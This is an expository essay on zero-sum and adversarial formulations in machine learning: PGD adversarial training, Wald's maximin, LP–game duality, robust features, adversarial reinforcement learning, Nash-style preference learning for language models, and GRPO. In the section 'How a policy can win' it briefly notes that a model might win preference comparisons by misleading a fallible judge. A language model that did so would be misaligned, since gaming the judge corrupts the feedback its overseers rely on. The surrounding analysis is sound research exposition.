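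The PGD search could also have stopped at weak alterations. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. It found many different alterations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a classifier that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

Adversarial training lowered their larger CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered test pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 45.8 percent of pictures altered by a 20-step search. Very small networks trained against a strong search couldn't learn the task and gave every picture the same label.

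Adversarial training is therefore zero-sum in form, but only the classifier learns. It gets the ordinary supervised update, computed on harder images, and its gradient is not reversed as a GAN generator's is. The sign is reversed in the search for those images, which tries to increase the classifier's loss but has no parameters that could store learned behavior.

### An adversary that reduces to a formula

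Even the search is unnecessary for a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get w·x, then outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is y(w·x), where y is the correct output. It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is the sum's distance from zero.

A change δ alters the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. Each input then costs ε times the absolute value of its weight, so

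worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.1. The ordinary margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the worst-case margin is 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Direct calculation gives the same result. The worst change is (−0.1, +0.1), which turns x into (0.9, 0.6) and makes the margin 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear classifier, minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)). Putting the worst-case margin into this expression gives the whole adversarial objective:

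min_w average of log(1 + e^(ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) − y(w·x)))

The inner maximization has disappeared, leaving a single minimization with a penalty on large weights. A programmer given only this formula could train the same classifier without knowing that anyone had described it as a game.

The formula resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty in adversarial training reduces the margin, so it matters less when the classifier is confident, whereas the weight decay penalty stays the same however large the margin is. In the example, the adversarial penalty raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.263. If the ordinary margin were 10, the same penalty would raise the loss by less than 0.0001.

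The formula also shows why tiny changes can cause so many errors. The loss of margin is ε times the average absolute weight times the number of inputs, and a picture has many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on ordinary digits and 99 percent when every pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white.

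They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) accepts that the formula gives the strongest possible attack of this kind on a linear model, but rejects the extension to deep networks. There is no such exact formula for the worst change in a deep network, so PGD approximates it.

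Even for deep networks, the game is only one description of adversarial training, and Goodfellow and colleagues list others. The procedure also minimizes an upper bound on the average loss when random noise of up to ε affects each pixel. It can also be seen as active learning, in which a learner requests labels for the examples it finds hardest, except that adversarial training copies each label from the nearby original example instead of requesting it.

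Random noise can't simply replace the search for adversarial examples. A network trained with random noise still misclassified between 86 and 90 percent of adversarial digits, because random changes mostly cancel out. A network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9 percent, but it was tested against the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained against large one-step changes had no resistance to a search with many steps.

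### Nature as an opponent

Mądry and colleagues trace their objective, which treats the worst case as an opponent, to Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Wald studied how to choose when the result depends on facts that one doesn't know and can't assign probabilities to. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that he adapted John von Neumann's theory of games by making the uncertainty, or "Nature", the opposing player.

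Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios. The entries are payoffs in dollars.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Wald's rule picks option 1 because its worst payoff is the highest. But option 3 pays more than option 1 in three of the five scenarios, and would average $6.20 against $5.60 if the scenarios were equally likely.

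The usual objection is that Nature has no interest in making anyone lose. In the table, the worst scenario for option 2 is the fourth and the worst for option 3 is the third, so the rule treats Nature as if it picked the scenario after seeing the choice. Real weather does not depend on whether someone has brought an umbrella. *Games and Decisions*, the 1957 textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, gives an extreme case in which one option pays either 0 or 100, depending on the facts, and another pays 1 in either case. Wald's rule selects the certain 1, and would still do so if the 100 were a million.

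Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, objected to minimax rules because, he argued, people can and should assign personal probabilities to scenarios. His book has one chapter on the parallel between minimax decisions and two-person games and another on objections to minimax rules. In the preface to the second edition, he lists these rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

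He also distinguished loss from negative income, defining loss as the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available choice in the same scenario. The largest loss is 5 for option 1, 7 for option 2 and 4 for option 3, so a minimax rule applied to losses picks option 3. The recommendation changes, even though the scenarios and payoffs are the same, because the imaginary opponent maximizes a different quantity.

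The rule can also be derived without an opponent. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. In the version published in 1954, he showed that Wald's rule is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms. One of them, symmetry, requires that relabeling the scenarios make no difference. The axioms are conditions on how a person ranks options, and none of them assumes that Nature has a motive.

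Some minimax problems involve no uncertainty. Sniedovich describes one that James Joseph Sylvester posed in 1857, finding the smallest circle that contains a given set of points. The center of that circle minimizes the distance to the farthest point. The same mathematics can place an ambulance station. If three towns lie along a road at kilometers 0, 2 and 10, the best site is at kilometer 5, where no town is more than 5 kilometers away. The inner maximization finds the farthest town for each possible site, but that town is not an adversary.

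Whether the objection to Wald's rule applies to adversarial training depends on where the classifier will be used. If someone will try to fool it, planning for the worst case is sensible. If not, the training has lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 percent to 87.3 percent for little benefit. The training objective is the same in both situations, so you can't tell from it whether a real opponent exists.

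### A bakery as a zero-sum game

The same point follows more generally from a theorem about linear programs. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums, and companies use them to plan production, shipping and staffing. Any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves can be written as a linear program, and the reverse is nearly true.

Turning a game into a program is easier than the reverse. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p. Player 1's expected payoff is 2p − 1 if player 2 shows heads and 1 − 2p if player 2 shows tails. Player 1 then chooses p to maximize u subject to 2p − 1 ≥ u and 1 − 2p ≥ u, and player 2 appears in the program only as these two inequalities. The solution is p = ½ and u = 0, as before.

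*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies this conversion to a zero-sum game between two ways of choosing among a language model's answers. The method samples N answers, estimates how often people would prefer each one to each of the others, and solves a linear program for the probability of giving each answer, in which N inequalities represent the opponent.

The other direction, from program to game, has a longer history. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) recounts that in October 1947 George Dantzig explained his developing ideas about linear programming to von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, and if both have solutions, their best values are equal. Von Neumann conjectured that this result was equivalent to his 1928 minimax theorem, which says that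 a zero-sum game has the same value whichever player's guarantee one calculates.

A baker has 4 kilograms of flour. Each batch of bread needs 2 kilograms and earns $3. The program is to maximize 3x subject to 2x ≤ 4, where x is the number of batches, and the answer is two batches, which earn $6. The dual program gives the lowest price per kilogram, y, at which the flour in a batch is worth at least what the batch earns. It minimizes 4y subject to 2y ≥ 3, and the answer is $1.50, which values all the flour at $6.

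Dantzig's 1951 construction combines the two programs into a single game. Both players have the same three moves, which we can call price, batches and scale. Each cell shows what the row player wins from the column player.

| | Price | Batches | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Batches | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Scale | 4 | −3 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, taken from the numbers in the baker's problem. Price wins 2 against batches, batches wins 3 against scale, and scale wins 4 against price. At equilibrium, each player chooses price with probability 3/9, batches with probability 4/9 and scale with probability 2/9, and every move then earns zero on average. Dividing the probabilities of batches and price by the probability of scale gives the baker's solution of 2 batches (4/9 ÷ 2/9) and 1.5 dollars per kilogram (3/9 ÷ 2/9).

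The last step fails if the probability of scale is zero. Dantzig knew his proof needed an extra assumption to deal with this, and von Stengel shows that the assumption is strong enough to prove duality directly, without any game. Ilan Adler repaired the argument in 2013. Later versions add a row to the game, so its solution gives either an optimal plan or a proof that none exists. *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem* (2024) traces more than seven decades of this work and calls the two directions of the equivalence qualitatively different.

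The baker has no opponent, and baking bread at a profit harms no one. The baker's problem can still be written exactly as a zero-sum game, as can any linear program that has a solution. So being able to write an objective as a two-player zero-sum game doesn't show that a second party exists, or that anyone wants to hurt one. This argument doesn't cover cases where the second player is an actual learning system.

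### Should the attacker's payoff mirror the defender's?

Adversarial training may not work best as a zero-sum game. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) start from the quantity both sides are supposed to optimize, which is whether the classifier gets the label right. For each picture, this quantity jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Developers replace it with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

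With suitable scaling, the cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error it replaces. The classifier can therefore limit the error by lowering the cross-entropy, but when the attacker raises the cross-entropy, the error doesn't necessarily rise.

An example with ten categories, based on one of theirs, shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the attacker can choose between two alterations of a picture:

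- With alteration A, the classifier gives the correct category a probability of 0.11, one wrong category 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. It is very unsure but still right. The cross-entropy is −log 0.11 = 2.21.
- With alteration B, it gives the correct category 0.49 and one wrong category 0.51. It is wrong, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.49 = 0.71.

A search that maximizes the cross-entropy picks A and misses the mistake. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the score of the best wrong category minus the score of the correct one. On the probabilities above, this difference is −0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. A positive difference always means an error, so the attacker picks B. The method runs a separate search for each wrong category, nine for CIFAR-10, and keeps the result with the largest difference. The classifier still minimizes the cross-entropy, so the game is no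 longer zero-sum, just as a GAN stops being zero-sum with the non-saturating loss.

They tested the change on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and ε = 8/255. Under standard adversarial training, accuracy on altered test pictures often peaks partway through and then falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. The table compares the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the network chosen on separate validation data, with the last one. Both methods used ten search steps during training. APGD is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

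| Test pictures | Standard, best | Standard, last | Non-zero-sum, best | Non-zero-sum, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.71% | 83.21% | 85.37% | 85.30% |
| Altered by 10-step PGD | 46.74% | 39.90% | 45.67% | 45.39% |
| Altered by APGD | 44.36% | 42.62% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

The non-zero-sum version hardly deteriorated. Its best checkpoint was somewhat more accurate on unaltered pictures than the standard one but no more robust, so a developer who stops training at the right moment gains little robustness from it. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of giving the attacker the wrong loss. The PGD figures fit this explanation well, but the APGD figures fit it less well, since the standard network lost under 2 points against APGD and almost 7 against PGD. Oddly, the last standard network did worse against PGD, the weaker attack, than against APGD.

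The attacker and the classifier remain opposed without the zero-sum form. The original objective rewards the attacker for making the classifier unsure, which may not cause any errors, while the new one rewards it directly for causing errors. The attacker therefore became better at doing damage when its payoff stopped being the exact negative of the classifier's, so whether payoffs cancel is a separate question from how much harm a player can do.

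### What robust classifiers learn

Only the classifier retains anything from training, so any lasting effect of this game must be found there. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localized and easier to interpret than those of an ordinary one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel in a picture influenced the loss. The plots looked like noise for an ordinary network, but for robust networks they followed the edges and shapes that a person would use to recognize the object.

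The explanation uses a made-up dataset, simplified here. The first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label 95 percent of the time. Another 10,000 weak features are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so their average points to the correct label about 99.9 percent of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on them. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 away from the correct label moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. The same shift barely affects the first feature, so a classifier trained against such changes has to use that feature and is limited to 95 percent accuracy.

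On this account, training against an adversary teaches a classifier which features of the data to ignore. The features it keeps are also useful for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Hadi Salman and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and adapted them to other image-recognition tasks. The robust classifiers were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better on the new tasks. As with reused GAN discriminators, the knowledge transferred is about pictures.

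Robustness has improved slowly. The usual measure on CIFAR-10 is accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, with ε = 8/255. Among the leading models that Robey and colleagues tested, the best from 2021 scored 66.58 percent and the best from 2023 scored 70.69 percent. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74 percent. They estimated that larger networks and more data would raise the score to at most about 90 percent. They also estimated that people would do no better, because some of the permitted changes make a picture no longer look like its original category.

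### When the adversary is a trained policy

In one branch of the field, the adversary does learn. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, hop or balance. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a network that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. Policies that work in a simulator often fail when the robot's weight or the floor's friction changes slightly. To prepare the robot's policy for such changes, the researchers trained a second policy to push on the robot's body, for example on its feet. The second policy's reward is the negative of the robot policy's reward.

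The robot's policy and its opponent take turns learning, each while the other is held fixed. In tests with altered mass and friction, robots trained this way did better than robots trained without an opponent. The opponent's pushes stand in for everything that might differ between the simulator and the real world, so the opponent has the role that Wald gave to Nature.

Unlike Wald's Nature or a PGD search, the pushing policy has parameters that persist between episodes. It chooses each push based on the robot's state, and a researcher could save it and run it against a robot it wasn't trained against. If it then pushed that robot over, it would have a disposition to topple robots. It can also apply no force, so a push is a harming action if the robot's policy counts as a party that can be worse off.

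The disposition could still come from a narrow skill, such as pushing sideways whenever one foot is off the ground. As with greed and spite in matching pennies, we can't tell from the reward whether the policy has such a skill or a preference for the robot to fail. A test would have to give the policy the same reward whether or not it pushes.

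## How does learning from preferences become a constant-sum game?

Nobody has a formula for how good an answer to an open question is, so developers of language models collect comparisons. A person, or another language model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to train on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which converts them into a score for each answer and then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers, a problem with only one player. Nash-style preference learning trains on the comparisons directly, without scores, which turns the problem into a game between two players, usually copies of the same model.

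### One score per answer

RLHF normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer y has a score r(y) and that

probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. Chess ratings work in the same way.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent of the time, and C to A 80 percent of the time. No scores can fit these figures, because r(A) would have to be above r(B), r(B) above r(C), and r(C) above r(A). If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal for B and C and 0.41 lower for A. The fitted model then predicts that people prefer B to A 60 percent of the time, when they actually prefer A to B 60 percent of the time.

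*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that the scores also depend on which pairs people compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the scores would fit the remaining data perfectly and A would have the highest score. RLHF would then train the model to give A, although people prefer C to A four times out of five.

Cycles can arise even if everyone is consistent. Pásztor and colleagues use the classic example of three equal groups, who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The 60-70-80 cycle can't come from consistent people alone. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if everyone were consistent, the percentages would total at most 200, but they total 210. If each judge has a fixed opinion on every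 pair, at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclic preferences. Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have such preferences, but Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in human feedback and in the judgments of language models.

Scores can also cause trouble when preferences don't form a cycle. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) consider two answers that each appeal to half the population. If a small fitting error gives one answer a slightly higher score, a model trained to maximize the score will give that answer almost every time.

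### The preference game

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed learning a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For the cycle above, the model's outputs form the preference matrix P, where each entry is the probability that a person prefers the row's answer to the column's.

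| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For any two answers A and B, the entry for A against B and the entry for B against A sum to 1. An answer compared with itself gets one half.

Each player chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. Player 1's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that people prefer an answer drawn from its policy π to one drawn from Player 2's policy π′. Player 2's payoff is the probability of the opposite preference. The payoffs sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting one half from each makes it zero-sum.

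Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The preference model is more reliable for answers like those it learned from, and developers may want to stay near a model that they know to be safe. With the penalty, player 1's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the divergence from the analysis of GANs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the payoff in this form for both players. Each player loses its own penalty and gains its rival's, so the penalties cancel and the payoffs still sum to 1.

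The last term raises a player's payoff when its rival moves away from the reference model. The player can't control that, so the term doesn't affect its choices. The term doesn't appear in the gradient that Munos and colleagues use for training, whose only penalty is the player's own. Removing the term wouldn't change training, but the payoffs would no longer have a constant sum.

### Solving the cycle

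If a player always gives the same answer, the opponent can choose one that usually beats it. A loses to C 80 percent of the time, B loses to A 60 percent of the time, and C loses to B 70 percent of the time. The players therefore have to randomize, as in matching pennies.

Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. To check this, compare each answer with the mixture:

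- A wins with probability 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.5.
- B wins with probability 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/6 = 0.5.
- C wins with probability 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.5.

No answer beats the mixture, so no mixture of answers beats it either.

As in the baker's game, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins over one half are 0.1 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C and 0.3 for C against A, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2:3:1. B has the largest share because it beats C, which has the largest margin, against A.

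The equilibrium policy also changes less abruptly than the model with the highest expected score when the population changes slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. The model with the highest expected score always gives one answer if a particular group is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives a different answer if that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

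### Elections without an opponent

Voting theorists reached the same solution decades earlier. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) with maximal lotteries, a rule that elects a candidate at random, with probabilities chosen so that voters do not on balance prefer any other lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) equates these lotteries with the maximin strategies of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are the majority margins between pairs of candidates.

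A candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. In the example, this would happen if people preferred A to C 60 percent of the time, since A would then beat both rivals. Swamy and colleagues also note that if two populations have the same maximal lottery, merging them doesn't change it.

The candidates in such an election are the game's moves, like heads and tails in matching pennies. The two players who choose lotteries exist only in the calculation. The zero-sum game is a way to calculate fair odds, so playing it does nothing to anyone. Losing candidates may be disappointed, but any rule for filling a single seat leaves the other candidates without it.

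### Both players are the same model

In an equilibrium, each player's policy must be a best reply to the other's, which normally gives two conditions. The preference game treats its players alike, so if both use the same policy, the two conditions become one. Leaving aside the penalty, no answer may beat that policy more than half the time.

Swamy and colleagues used this symmetry to remove one of the two players from training. If two learners start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, they face the same losses, because opposite entries in P sum to 1. They therefore make the same updates and stay identical throughout training. A developer can keep just one copy and compare its answers with each other, which is called self-play. This halves the memory needed for the models and avoids the instability that comes from training two networks against each other, as GANs do.

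A policy's average win rate against itself is always exactly one half. Its payoff in the game can't rise however much its answers improve, so developers have to measure progress against another model.

### One update, step by step

The method of Swamy and colleagues is self-play preference optimization (SPO). When there is a single prompt with a short list of possible answers, it computes each answer's win rate against the current policy and then sets

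new share ∝ old share × e^(η × win rate)

where η is the step size and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows one update of the three-answer example, with η = 1 and equal shares at the start.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against the old policy | 0.433 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Multiplier | 1.542 | 1.705 | 1.705 |
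| New share | 0.311 | 0.344 | 0.344 |

The new policy beats the old one 50.2 percent of the time. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that any policy produced by this kind of update has an average win rate of at least 50 percent against its predecessor.

However, the policy is moving away from the equilibrium. A starts at its equilibrium share of 1/3, but the first update reduces it, and a second reduces it further, to 0.290. The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy rises from 0.087 to 0.088 after one update and 0.089 after two. In a cycle, each policy can beat the one before it without the series getting closer to the equilibrium.

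Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, given enough updates and suitable step sizes. But the average is awkward to use, because a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Rosset and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest using the version that does best on validation data, which the theorem about averages doesn't cover.

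Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, avoids the circling by blending the current policy with the reference model before each update. It computes win rates against this blend and applies the multipliers to the blend's shares. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the first update is the same as before. At the start of the second, blending moves A's share from 0.311 back up to 0.314. These small corrections accumulate, and the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

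Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates, with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, though convergence may be faster in practice. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of every answer separately. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so developers use gradient steps on sampled answers.

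### Variants and their results

Later methods change the rival or the order of play. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single rival with several, usually earlier versions of the model. In the Stackelberg version by Pásztor and colleagues, a "Leader" answers first, then a "Follower" sees that answer and tries to give a better one.

| Method | What an answer competes against | What provably approaches the equilibrium |
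|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | A blend of the current and reference models | The latest policy |
| SPO | Other answers from the current policy | The average policy |
| Direct Nash optimization | Answers from the current policy and, in practice, from a stronger model | The average policy |
| Multiplayer | Answers from several policies | The average policy, if all players share one judge |
| Stackelberg | A revision written after seeing the answer | The average policies |

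The experiments used different models, tasks and judges, so they don't rank the methods.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. It preferred summaries from the best Nash-MD model to those from an RLHF model 59.8 percent of the time, and to those from plain self-play 59.2 percent of the time. A model trained only against the fixed reference model beat that reference 94.3 percent of the time but won just 14.8 percent of its comparisons with the RLHF model, so training against one fixed opponent prepared it poorly for others. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF isn't entirely fair, because the two methods depend on separately trained preference and reward models.

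Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots and small artificial problems, not on language models. In problems with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while a score-based method usually settled on a single option. They gave a four-legged robot a task in which each finishing position lost to those in the 45-degree wedge ahead of it. During training, the robot's finishing positions traced full circles, as the theory predicts for a cycle. When they reversed some of the judge's preferences at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the score-based method on some tasks, because fitting scores averages out some of the noise.

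The practical version of direct Nash optimization works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model adds its own.
2. A language model rates all the answers.
3. The procedure keeps only pairs with clearly different ratings.
4. Training raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

Rosset and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges a model's answers against those of a fixed opponent. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 7 to 33 percent.

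Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the procedure independently and tried it on two other models. Against GPT-4o, the corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, and that of Mistral 7B from 6.8 to 18.4 percent. These gains may partly reflect the test setup, because GPT-4o rated the training answers, wrote the stronger model's answers and judged the final test, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Mistral's average answer also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. Leaving out the stronger model's answers, or changing how the procedure selected pairs, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Much of the method's success may therefore come from imitating a better model, and Tsai and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure.

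Wu and colleagues tested multiplayer training with and without a constant sum. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model against its own earlier versions, with one judge for all players. It scored 57.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, while the best two-player method they tried scored 56.1. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, the scores were 52.3 and 48.0. They then gave each player its own judge. Two players could now both win by their own judges' standards, so the payoffs no longer had a constant sum and the convergence proof no longer applied. The three models trained this way still had similar scores to the first model, between 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and between 50.3 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard.

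With more than two players, the players may use different policies at equilibrium even if the game is symmetric. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that its multiplayer game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, but adds that there may be other equilibria in which they don't.

Taking turns removes the need to randomize. In the three-answer example, if the Leader gives A, the Follower replies with C and the Leader wins only 20 percent of the time. The Leader wins 30 percent of the time if it gives C and 40 percent if it gives B, so it gives B, and the Follower replies with A.

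One network can play both roles. Pásztor and colleagues make it the Follower by showing it the first answer with the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" In tests with a small model, the revision beat the first answer 60.5 percent of the time according to their preference model. The first answers were about as good as those of Nash-MD, and the revisions beat Nash-MD 59.4 percent of the time. In a larger model, revision raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.0 to 44.6 percent but lowered accuracy on a test of following exact instructions from 71.7 to 61.9 percent.

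A revision by the Follower, which is the Leader's adversary in the game, can also help a reader whose taste differs from the majority's. In the example with three equal groups, a reader who asks for three answers from the equilibrium policy has a 70 percent chance of seeing their favorite. If a Follower writes the second and third answers, the chance rises to 100 percent, because the three answers go once around the cycle.

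Researchers have also taken the approach beyond text. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses self-play to train diffusion models, which generate images.

### How a policy can win

All these methods reward a policy when people or judges prefer its answer to another, so one answer's gain is the other's loss. But a policy can only write its own answer. It can't delete the rival answer, add mistakes to it or stop the judge from reading it. If answer A beats B but loses to C, A's text is the same in both comparisons and only its score differs.

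The policy therefore wins by producing an answer that the judge prefers, which may be one that misleads the judge if the judge is fallible. This holds even for the Follower, which receives the rival answer before replying but can't change it. So the preference game lacks the harmful action that a test for spite would need. In self-play, the same model also produces both the winning and losing answers.

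Preference learning is still a better example for the counterexample argument than GANs in one respect, because language models can describe other people's preferences in detail. But it doesn't test the capable-learner thesis. Comparing answers never gives a model the chance to hurt anyone, so good behavior in this training doesn't show that the model has no wish to harm a rival.

### Numbers that sum to zero without a contest

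Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, involves a different kind of zero sum. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each gets a reward that doesn't depend on the others, such as 1 for a correct solution to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which gives values called advantages that sum to zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

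Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives advantages of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to zero. Subtracting the average makes any set of rewards sum to zero. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sum.

Each answer's advantage depends on how the other answers did. If the second answer had also been correct, the average would have been 0.75 and the first answer's advantage would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The model writes each answer separately, without seeing the rest, so one answer can't cause a mistake in another, even though a table of the payoffs looks like a contest in which each answer gains from the others' mistakes.

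Subtracting the average also leaves the goal of training unchanged. Because the answers are independent, the other answers' rewards cancel out of the expected gradient. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected gradient is therefore the same as for the original rewards, multiplied by ¾ in a group of four. The model still learns to solve the problem, and the subtraction only makes the individual updates less noisy.

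## Can a learner tell from its own training signal that its game is zero-sum?

Whether a game is zero-sum depends on both players' payoffs, but most training methods adjust each player using only that player's own payoff. The fact that one payoff is the negative of the other therefore has no direct effect on the learner. This may help explain why GANs and similar methods have not produced anything like malice, but the explanation doesn't cover learning methods that use the opponent's payoff.

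### Learning from one's own payoff

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoff function and on what the others are doing, but not on the others' payoff functions. The condition is realistic for most learners, because it is much easier to observe what other players do than why they do it. Under this condition, if a player has the same payoff function in two games, and everyone is currently playing the same way in both, the player's next adjustment is the same in both.

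Ordinary gradient training fits this definition. Updating θ requires the learner's own loss, its current parameters and the opponent's current behavior. Reinforcement learning usually requires even less, since it estimates the gradient from the learner's own actions and rewards. The players in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) learn zero-sum games without information about the opponent's objective. In the version with the least information, they also don't observe the opponent's actions and may have no information that an opponent exists.

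Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this lack of information limits what players can learn. If players adjust smoothly and deterministically to the current state of play, no uncoupled process reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their later paper, *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), allows random moves and some memory. In its simple rule, a player repeats its move if every player has just made the same move twice in a row and its own move is a best reply. Otherwise it picks a move at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, players who follow this rule eventually settle on one without learning anything about each other's payoffs.

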